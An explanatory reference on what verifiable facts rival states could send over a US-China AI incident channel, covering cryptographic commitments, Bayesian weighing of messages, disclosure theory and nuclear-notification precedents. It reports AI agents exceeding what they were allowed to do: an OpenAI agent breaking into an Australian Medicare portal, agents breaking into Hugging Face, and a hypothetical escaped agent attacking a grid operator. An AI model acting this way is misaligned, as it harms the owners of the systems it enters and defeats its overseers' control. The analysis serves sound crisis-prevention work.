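# What technical facts rival states could verifiably share during an AI crisis

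## AI crisis channels and why their messages are hard to believe

An AI crisis channel is an agreed line between governments for urgent messages about an incident involving an AI system, such as a cyberattack that no official ordered or a model that its developer no longer controls. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026. The obvious precedent is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which let each side ask what was happening before acting on a guess. An AI incident is harder to explain over such a line than a stray missile, because both sides can partly track a missile with radar and satellites. The evidence of what an AI system did, and on whose instructions, is mostly in computer records, and the country under suspicion usually holds the fullest ones.

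Suppose engineers at an electricity grid operator find an intruder in their network. It tries thousands of passwords a minute, rewrites its tools when a defence blocks them and works all night without pausing, so the engineers conclude that software is choosing the steps by itself. The traffic comes from a data centre in a rival state. A few hours later, the rival's government sends a message saying that an AI system got out of a company's test, that the company has switched it off and that nobody meant any harm.

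That could well be true. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A month later, some 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). But other explanations fit what the grid engineers saw equally well. The rival government may have ordered the attack and prepared the excuse in advance. Criminals may have rented or hijacked the machines, or a third country may have used them, hoping the two rivals would blame each other.

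A guilty government would send much the same message, so receiving it should hardly change anyone's view of which story is right. Yet the receiving government's response depends on which story is right. It must decide whether to cut network links, strike back at the data centre, put forces on alert, or wait while the other side cleans up.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told reporters after trade talks with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok note that he did not explain how it would work. Four days later China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue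 on AI* (2026).

President Xi Jinping was by then in Washington on a state visit, and the White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on 25 September, Washington time. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the fact sheet's two AI items. One is a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026. The other is a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. The fact sheet does not define "incident".

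China's account followed on 26 September and matches it in substance. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same two items, a dialogue with its next round in November and a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the Chinese foreign ministry's statement as one page long and light on details. The statement also covered a separate undertaking, a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

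According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text refers only to AI. The difference probably matters little, since American officials use "super intelligence" for the technology in general. Read literally, though, the term suggests a system far beyond human ability. An ordinary commercial model loose in a port's network would then be an incident under the Chinese wording but arguably not under the American one, and an official who didn't want to report it could use the difference as an excuse.

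The American descriptions of the trigger for notification have also changed. In September, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. By November, in EconoTimes' paraphrase, he was describing swift notification of a serious incident involving a government's own SI models. The later wording leaves unclear who should report an attack if a stolen or rented model from an American company runs it from a Chinese data centre.

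The arrangement also faces a political limit. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. That position is hard to reconcile with a standing international inspectorate that could visit a data centre and settle a dispute. For now, evidence that persuades the receiver will mostly have to come through the channel itself or from the receiver's own networks.

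### What November added

Chinese commentators expected the November round to settle the details. On 2 October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which listed what remained to be settled. It cited a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The list included most of what a working channel needs: what counts as a major risk, which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how fast it must report them, what information it should share, and what happens if it fails to report.

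On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list that item. A week after the speech, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

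Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" and added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither remark concerned the incident channel, so the gaps that EconoTimes had listed two days earlier remained.

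It is unclear whether the dialogue also held its own session that month. On 24 November, the caption to the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

There is an agreement to have a channel, but very little is public about what anyone would say on it. States can still shape the messages, including the first notice, which should at least cover what happened, where, and whether it is contained. EconoTimes, citing Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that without shared criteria for when to notify and how to respond, one side may misread a technical event as an attack.

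### Earlier hotlines, and a call that went through

Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. The two countries set up a link between their presidents in 1998. Lim and Kok recall that when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the following year, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and American calls to Beijing again went unanswered for hours. The Defense Telephone Link, which has connected the Pentagon and China's defence ministry since 2008, needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and an automated intrusion could be complete in that time. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Chinese ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

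People chose not to pick up, perhaps because no official wanted to speak before the leadership had settled on a position. The equipment does not appear to have been at fault. The remedies are organisational, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists several in Lim and Kok's article: named points of contact, an agreed classification of incidents, and emergency procedures. Sun also argues that the channel does not require strategic trust first, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. This seems right, at least for getting calls answered, because two governments that distrust each other can still staff a desk around the clock.

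A government may receive a message and still not believe it, and the Belgrade bombing shows this problem better than any of the missed calls. In June 1999 an American envoy, Thomas Pickering, went to Beijing and explained that intelligence officers had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency but had located it wrongly, working from maps and databases that did not show the Chinese embassy at its current address. The Chinese government rejected the account. All the supporting evidence, from the maps to the description of how officers chose targets, came from the United States, and China had no good way to test it, so a faster phone line would not have made the explanation more believable.

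The rest of this reference takes up the second question, what a message could contain that a distrustful receiver can test for itself. US-China relations in 2026 make the question a practical one. In September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of running "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by harvesting their output, a charge that Beijing called groundless. A sender in either capital has to assume that the people who read its technical evidence will pass it on to a competitor. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports, but he warns that distrust could obstruct even that. Lim and Kok point out that the plan lacks private-sector involvement. This matters because in an incident like the one at the grid operator, the company that ran the test would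 have the records, and its government would at best get them second.

### Models, records and commitments

A few technical terms come up in nearly every kind of evidence that a sender might offer.

A *model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, computer code or other output. Its *weights* are a very large set of numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A model developed in one country can therefore carry out an attack from a data centre in another without its developer's knowledge. The intruder in the grid operator's network is an *agent*, a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to work towards a goal step by step.

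*Telemetry* means the records that computers and networks make automatically as they run, such as who logged in, which commands ran, and how much data went where and when. The grid operator and the data centre each have telemetry from their own end of the attack. But telemetry consists of files, and anyone who controls a file can edit it. Three tools from cryptography limit how much someone can alter these files without being detected.

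The first is the *hash*, a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but capitalizing the "h" changes that to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 code, or to recover an unknown file from its code except by guessing. If two governments hold the same hash, they can later confirm that they are looking at exactly the same file.

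A *digital signature* lets the receiver of a message verify who sent it. The sender keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives the receiver a matching public key ahead of time. The sender computes the signature from the message and the private key, and the receiver checks it with the public key. The check fails if someone alters the message on the way or forges one without the private key. This protects a crisis channel against a third party who impersonates one of the two governments to start a quarrel. A signature does not show that a message is true, since a government can also sign a false statement.

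A *commitment* is a hash that the sender hands over now in order to fix the content of something it may show later. Suppose the sender has eight leading AI companies and knows on Monday that the escaped agent belonged to the fifth of them. It does not want to name the company yet, but it does want credit later for having known. Sending the hash of the company's name would be a mistake, because the receiver could hash all eight names and see which one matched. So the sender first picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the name *m*, and sends only the hash of the two together:

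*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

The receiver stores *c* and its arrival time. It cannot work out the name, because it would also have to guess *r*, and a random 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. On Wednesday the receiver's own investigators conclude from their telemetry that the agent came from the fifth company, and they keep this to themselves. On Thursday the sender opens the commitment by sending *r* and *m*. The receiver computes the hash and finds that it equals *c*, which shows that the sender had settled on the fifth company by Monday. The sender therefore could not have fitted its story to the receiver's findings.

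The same procedure works for a log of many gigabytes, and *c* is still 64 characters long. A commitment does not prove that the log is true, since the sender could have invented it on Sunday night before committing to it. But the commitment prevents the sender from revising the log afterwards, so a false log has to agree with evidence that the receiver holds and the sender has never seen.

A sender could cheat by submitting eight commitments on Monday, one for each company, and opening only the one that suits it on Thursday. The receiver can prevent this by accepting only one commitment for each question, with the question written next to it in plain words, and by asking about any commitment the sender never opens.

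## How to judge whether a fact is worth sending

A commitment fixes the content of a message, but someone still has to choose that content. The government of the country the agent came from could send hundreds of facts about the attack on the grid operator, from the name of the company to the make of its servers. Most of them would not change the receiver's view, and some would reveal things to a rival that the sender would rather keep secret.

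Three tests help decide whether a fact is worth sending. The first is whether it would change a decision. A list of the network addresses the agent is using lets engineers block it, but knowing the size of the agent's model doesn't help the receiver decide whether to strike back or wait. The second is whether the receiver can check the fact in time. A proof that takes three weeks to verify can't affect a cabinet meeting this evening, though it may help settle the dispute next month. The third is how much a capable rival could learn from the fact beyond what the sender meant to reveal.

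A fact doesn't have to do equally well on all three criteria. The receiver can block the listed addresses without believing the rest of the story, because blocking a few innocent machines for a day does little harm. The receiver would want much better evidence before calling off a retaliatory strike.

### Four grades of checking

Checks differ in how much they depend on the sender's cooperation and honesty. Four grades cover the cases that matter here:

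1. The receiver compares the fact with its own sensors and records. If the sender reports that the agent connected from 14 addresses between 02:10 and 05:40, the grid operator can look for the same addresses and times in its own telemetry. This takes minutes or hours, but it works only for events that left a trace on the receiver's side.
2. The receiver checks the fact by mathematics. It recomputes a hash, verifies a signature or runs the checking step of a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The first two take seconds. As with any commitment, a matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, not that it is true.
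3. The receiver relies on equipment or inspectors that both sides accept, such as a chip that signs a statement about the software it is running, or a team that visits the data centre. This can reach facts inside the sender's territory. The two governments have to agree on the arrangements beforehand, and they are unlikely to manage that on the night of an attack.
4. The receiver can only trust the sender. "Nobody ordered this" usually belongs here, since an order may leave no trace that an outsider could find.

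Trust is the weakest grade, but a statement that relies on it can still be some evidence if lying would seriously harm the government that makes it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure rivals that fear its future AI systems. One method is "tying hands", in which a government makes a public promise so that breaking it would damage its reputation at home and abroad. A president's televised denial similarly puts more at risk than an unsigned note. Patell and Guest add that the penalty has to exceed what the government would gain by breaking its word, and in a serious attack that gain could be large.

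Most messages contain claims of different grades. Take the sentence "An agent escaped from a company's test at 01:50, attacked you from these addresses, and stopped at 05:40 when we switched it off." The grid operator can confirm the addresses and the end of the traffic from its own records. It has to take the escape on trust. It also has to take the shutdown on trust, since the agent may have finished or moved elsewhere. A receiver should therefore grade each claim separately, or the claims it can confirm will make the others seem more credible than they should.

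### How far a message should move belief

A claim can pass a perfect check and still be useless as evidence of innocence. A government that ordered the attack would also know which addresses the agent used. What matters is how much more likely the message is under one explanation than under the other, and Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability the receiver gives to an accident before the message arrives, divided by the probability it gives to a deliberate attack. The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this message after an accident, divided by the probability of receiving it after a deliberate attack. The posterior odds are what the receiver's odds of an accident should be after the message arrives.

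Suppose the receiver initially believes there is a 20% chance that the attack was an accident, so the prior odds are 20/80, or 0.25. It then receives a bare denial. It estimates that governments would send one after 90% of accidents and 75% of deliberate attacks, which gives a ratio of 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, which is a probability of 0.30/1.30, or about 23%. The denial has therefore raised the probability of an accident by only about three percentage points.

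Now suppose the sender supplies evidence so hard to fake that it would be available after only 4.5% of deliberate attacks, but after 90% of accidents. The ratio is 20, so the odds of an accident rise to 5 to 1, and the receiver should consider an accident 83% likely.

| What arrives | After an accident | After a deliberate attack | Likelihood ratio | Belief in an accident, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
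| Accurate list of addresses | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Bare denial | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Evidence that is hard to fake | 90% | 4.5% | 20 | 83% |

The economist Paul Milgrom uses the same rule to define neutral news in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). A signal is neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, so it leaves every prior belief unchanged. The address list is neutral news about intent, but it is still very useful for blocking the agent.

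All three messages in the table are equally likely after an accident. They differ in value only because a guilty government could produce some of them more often than others. An official drafting a message should ask "could we have sent this if we had done it on purpose?" and keep looking for evidence until the answer is "probably not".

The rule also makes the first test more exact. Suppose the receiver will hold back from retaliating once it thinks an accident is more likely than not. To move from odds of 0.25 to odds of 1, it needs evidence with a ratio of at least 4. The strong evidence is well above that threshold, while the bare denial is well below it. If the receiver demands 90% confidence, the required ratio is 36, and even the strong evidence is not enough by itself. A more suspicious receiver that starts at 5% would reach only 51% after seeing the same evidence, so rivals with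 a bad history need better proof.

A state can multiply the ratios of two pieces of evidence only if a forger would have to fake each one separately. Two such pieces with a ratio of 5 each give a combined ratio of 25, which raises a 20% belief to 86%. The ratios of ten log files from a single server can't be multiplied this way, because a technician who can rewrite one file can probably rewrite them all.

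Nobody has statistics on how often guilty governments send convincing evidence, so every number here is a judgement, but writing the numbers down shows which judgement matters. If a second analyst thinks the sender could have faked the strong evidence in 30% of deliberate attacks rather than 4.5%, the ratio drops from 20 to 3 and the final belief from 83% to 43%. The two analysts disagree about how easy the evidence is to forge, which technical staff can investigate even when nobody can find out what the other government intended.

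### How small disclosures add up

The harm from disclosure is harder to judge one message at a time, because a rival can combine answers. Suppose a model scored 74 on a test marked in whole points from 1 to 100, and the sender will not reveal the score but will answer yes-or-no questions about it. The receiver asks whether the score is above 50, 75, 63, 69, 72, 73 and 74, in that order. The sender answers no for 75 and 74 and yes for the rest. These seven answers, which each looked harmless, give the receiver the exact score.

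Each answer roughly halves the remaining possibilities. Three answers would pick out one company from the eight in the earlier example, and seven could pick out one from as many as 2⁷ = 128. A rival could spread the questions over two years and put them to different officials, none of whom knew what the others had answered.

The sender can best protect itself by keeping a single record of everything it has disclosed, including public statements by its companies, and making someone responsible for checking each new answer against it. It can also agree in advance to answer only one fixed question, such as whether a model is above a set danger threshold. The rival then learns at most one yes or no about each model. If the threshold changes with every incident, the rival can again use the answers to narrow down a model's score.

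### What silence reveals

Refusing to answer also reveals information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) explains why, using the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box that can hold up to 100. The seller may be vague but may not lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore gains by revealing how many there are, and because the same reasoning applies at each lower number, all sellers end up revealing what they have.

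Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot falsify them. He also considers a buyer who has time to take in only a few of them. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. This version fits crisis messages well because they are short, and it gives the two sides a reason to agree on the list of questions beforehand, so that the sender cannot choose only the facts that suit it.

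Under the updating rule, silence could greatly lower the receiver's belief in an accident. If the strong evidence is available after 90% of accidents and 4.5% of deliberate attacks, it is missing after 10% of accidents and 95.5% of attacks. Its absence is then about a tenth as likely after an accident as after an attack, which would cut the receiver's belief in an accident from 20% to under 3%.

Before drawing such a harsh conclusion, the receiver should check that the economists' assumptions hold. Grossman assumes that communicating and checking a fact takes almost no effort, and Milgrom assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Neither is likely to be true in the first hours of an AI incident, when the company has the logs and its government may not know what is in them. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses this situation, in which the receiver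 is unsure whether the sender knows the fact, and finds that full disclosure no longer follows. Silence three hours into an incident is therefore weak evidence of guilt, but it is much stronger evidence if it continues into the third week, after the sender has told its own parliament that the investigation is complete.

People do not always reason as the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was missing. The players had no repeated feedback to learn from, and officials who use a crisis channel once a year will not have much either. Unlike the players, though, rival governments have a history of enmity and may well be too suspicious.

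A state can make its silence less informative by refusing consistently. If it announces in peacetime that it will never discuss the design of its military models, and refuses even when the answer would be harmless, it is about equally likely to refuse whether it is innocent or guilty. A refusal then barely changes the receiver's belief.

### When reassurance exposes too much

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq repeatedly obstructed weapons inspectors, and senior officials in Washington wrongly took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. It had none, and by 1996 it had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq was instead hiding how it protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The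 security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so an inspector who learned enough about how it had hidden the programmes would also learn how it guarded him.

An older explanation is that Iraq wanted Iran to think it still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject it, citing the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss the danger that the inspectors' requests posed to the regime.

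Coe and Vaynman build a general model from this conflict. In it, one state might arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it has not. The probability that monitoring would detect cheating, τ (tau), has to reach some minimum to deter it. But more intrusive monitoring also uncovers other military secrets, so above some maximum the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. A deal can exist only if the minimum is below the maximum. For example, if deterrence takes a 70% chance of detection but the inspected state becomes too exposed above 50%, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides. If monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

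The historical cases fit this quite well. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could watch under construction, but not armies or air forces, whose limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how depleted its stocks of war material were. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then concluded it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after American negotiators narrowed the demand. They proposed access to one production facility and a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, so the cases are better evidence that the conflict is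 real than that it explains most failures of arms control.

The sensor is also the most useful precedent for a crisis message. It revealed what mattered for the treaty and hid nearly everything else, which reduced exposure while keeping the check useful. Coe and Vaynman also suggest other remedies. A third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it. The CIA's penetration of the Iraq inspections shows how that trust can fail. Better sensing from outside can make inspections unnecessary, as satellites did for some Cold War agreements. In an AI incident, the closest equivalent is the victim's own network telemetry.

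AI looks like a bad case for arms control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely the technology has spread through armed forces and the economy. Agreements rarely emerged where the uses were hard to tell apart and the technology was widespread. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall in it. An inspector would need to see an AI system's inner workings to know what it was for, and that access might reveal much else.

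Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour rather than capabilities, and an incident channel does this. Its messages report what an AI system has done, often inside the receiver's own networks, so the receiver can check part of the report without an inspection. The drawback, they acknowledge, is that the response comes after the damage. In a later book, Vaynman is more hopeful about intrusive arrangements, arguing that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or domestic unrest can lead rivals to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

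Even good evidence about one incident is useful only for a limited time. Patell and Guest point out that a government's intentions can change, and that a much more powerful AI system could make past restraint a poor guide to future conduct. Proof that Tuesday's attack was an accident doesn't show what the government will do next year. But they also note that a rival uncertain about American aims and capabilities needs only enough reassurance to keep it from attacking. A crisis message may need to provide even less, just enough to keep the receiver from retaliating for a few days while investigators work.

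### Know-how and capability

Disclosing a fact can do two kinds of harm. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes them in discussing what unofficial US-China dialogues could safely cover. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced its systems already are. Sharing a training recipe is proliferation. Mentioning that a laboratory has begun testing its models for help with biological weapons can be unintended capabilities disclosure, because listeners may infer that the models are now good enough to need the test.

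The second kind of leak is easy to overlook because a statement can cause it without containing any technical detail. Guest and Williams give several examples. A sudden tightening of safeguards suggests that a developer now thinks its systems are more dangerous. A warning that dwells on cyberattacks suggests recent progress in that area. Some advice about testing is useful only for models above a certain level, so offering it implies that the sender has such a model. If the rival guesses right, it can invest in countermeasures, target a weakness, or act more boldly because it is no longer unsure what it faces. It may also guess wrong and react to an ability that does not exist.

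Know-how creates a different problem, because knowledge that makes AI safer can also make it more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which might let a rival "drive faster and more dangerously". For example, a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. RAND recalls that the United States shared with the Soviet Union its technology for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, but withheld it from Pakistan, fearing that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND largely accepts that China's researchers will find most of the same AI safety techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. It therefore prefers to discuss risk-management procedures and incident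 reporting, where China has its own experience. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident report.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would share more, with experts from both governments exchanging testing protocols and methods of reducing risk, including for cyberattacks and for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. RAND's warning applies directly to the cyber tests, and Guest and Williams similarly object to sharing tests of offensive abilities. They would rather start with tests of whether a system can evade human control, which a rival could less easily turn into a weapon, though even these tests might help the rival build better agents. The two governments can leave most of this dispute to their scheduled talks, because an urgent message on a crisis channel seldom needs to explain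 how a test works.

Incident reporting is generally a safe subject, but a particular report may not be safe to send. In the grid case, the sender might know which flaw in the operator's software the agent used to get in, and how the agent got past its own company's controls. The first fact is well worth sending. The operator needs it to fix the flaw and can confirm it on its own machines within hours, and the attack has already shown that the agent can exploit the flaw. The second fact would help the operator little that night, and a rival could learn from it how to build an agent that escapes, or how to break into the company.

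## The first notice: what happened, where, and whether it is contained

A first notice is a short message in which one government tells another that an incident has happened and what it knows so far. Its main use is to let the receiver start protecting its networks while both sides investigate. The sender will be tempted to wait, because it has to write the notice when it knows least about the incident.

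In 2026, OpenAI delayed telling Australia about a breach by one of its agents and ended up apologising. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI's security team later found the breach while reviewing past agent runs, and had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

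The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), his deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics.

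OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, but it conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and no rule about notices could have shortened that period. OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days. Australia is a friendly country and lost little from that wait, but a rival that had found the intruder itself during that time could easily have taken the eventual email for a cover story.

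The email's content was better than its timing. OpenAI wrote that the model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of its program files and settings, and created a small test file. Services Australia could test the main claim on its own machines and had confirmed the flaw by 15 September. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records. This was harder to check, and the company offered supporting evidence.

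### A short notice first, details afterwards

Nuclear accidents pose the same problem of timing, and states agreed on a solution in Vienna in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Article 2 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. The state must then "promptly" supply whatever information would help the affected countries limit the harm.

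Article 5 lists what belongs in the second message. Three of its eight items describe the accident itself: the time and place, the facility, and the "assumed or established cause" with its likely development. The other five concern what crosses the border and how to protect people from it, including the make-up of the radioactive release, the weather and the results of monitoring. None of the eight covers how the reactor works. A state has to provide only the data it has at the time, but it must add to them at intervals until the emergency ends. It must also answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

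The convention covers accidents at private as well as state facilities, so a government can report an accident without implying that it was at fault. An AI agreement would need the same rule, since most of the agents that might escape belong to companies.

The other useful precedent, the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988), covers planned events. It obliges Washington and Moscow to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the date, the launch area and the impact area. It requires much more precision about where the missile will land than about where it will start. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area, though it may choose how large an area to draw. It need only name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean for a submarine launch, presumably because a more exact position would help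 the other side find the submarine. The sender of an AI notice can similarly be exact about the receiver's servers and vague about its own data centre.

### The fields of a usable notice

In the grid operator case, a first notice written at about seven in the morning might look like this.

| Field | Example | How the receiver can check it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Connections to your network from 02:10 to 05:40 UTC. We found them at 06:20. | Its own logs show the connections, but not when the sender found them | How quickly the sender notices an escaped agent |
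| Systems and networks | Two servers at your grid operator, reached from the 14 addresses below | Its own logs | Roughly where the machines are, and how much of the agent's activity the sender can see |
| Kind of event | An AI agent guessed passwords and changed settings | Its own logs show the actions, but not always that an AI chose them | Little, because the attack has already shown it |
| Whether it continues | No traffic to you from these addresses since 05:40. We are searching for copies. | It can watch for new traffic, but cannot see copies | Whether the sender has lost control of the agent |
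| Steps taken | We disconnected the machines and saved their logs | It can see that the addresses no longer respond, and must trust the rest | How fast the government can act against a company |
| Not yet known | Who started the agent, and whether it copied itself | It can compare the gaps with what it learns later | Blind spots in the sender's monitoring |
| Next message | 10:00 UTC, even if there is nothing new | A clock | Almost nothing |

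Times should be in UTC, the world's reference time, because both sides will use them to match logs. In the Medicare case, Albanese, the prime minister, gave the UTC date for the breach, 18 June, but the Canberra date for the email, 10 September. Bot Mutiny counts 84 days between those dates, but the gap is 83 days in either time zone. An engineer who searched the wrong day's logs for an attack lasting three and a half hours would find nothing and might conclude that the sender had lied.

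The list of systems is the most useful field on the first morning. The grid operator already knows the addresses it saw, so the list is most valuable for the addresses it missed and any other organisations in the country that the agent contacted. Naming a second victim has a drawback for the sender, because it reveals that the sender's investigators can reconstruct what the agent did there and may even hold data that the agent copied.

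Describing the agent's behaviour is safer than using a category such as "malfunction", which assumes a cause. It also helps to state whether harm has occurred. The OECD's *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI news, separates an "incident", which has caused harm, from a "hazard", which could plausibly lead to one. Some hazards deserve a notice straight away. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, name three: theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Whoever detects the theft of a model is unlikely to see what the thieves later do with it, so if notice were required only after confirmed harm, it would come too late. Disclosure is riskier here than in the grid case, because a government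 that reports stolen weights also tells its rival's spies that there is a copy to look for.

The word "contained" causes the most trouble because it could mean that the traffic has stopped, that someone has switched off the machines, or that investigators have looked for copies elsewhere and found none. The receiver can confirm only the first for itself. Proving a shutdown requires the methods in "Showing that a system has been stopped". If the sender writes "contained" at 07:00 and the attack resumes from a new address at 08:00, the receiver will wonder whether the message was a trick to make it lower its guard. A narrower statement, such as "No traffic from these addresses since 05:40", would still be true after the attack resumed.

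The sender can also list requests under "steps taken", such as asking the receiver to block the addresses and keep its own logs. Both sides will need those logs for the comparison described in "Incident logs and the traces of an attack".

The list of unknowns protects the sender from seeming to have hidden something, though officials will want to cut it because it looks like a weakness. If the notice says that the sender does not know whether the agent copied itself, the sender can report a copy found later as an update. The sender can keep the entry general enough to avoid telling a rival exactly which network it cannot monitor.

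A fixed time for the next message gives the receiver a reason to wait until then before making any drastic decision. It also settles in advance how to interpret silence. Under the 1988 agreement, a launch notice stays valid for four days, and a side that cancels the launch or postpones it within that period need not report the change, so the other side knows that silence is normal. An AI channel needs the opposite rule, under which a missed message means that something is wrong and the receiver should call.

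### Observation before explanation

A sender who reports the addresses an agent connected from is giving an observation, but the claim that the agent escaped from a test is an explanation, and even an honest sender may get it wrong. In the first hours, the sender's engineers may have seen only that a process on a company's machines was contacting the grid operator. A faulty test could explain that, but so could a criminal with a stolen password or an employee working for a third country.

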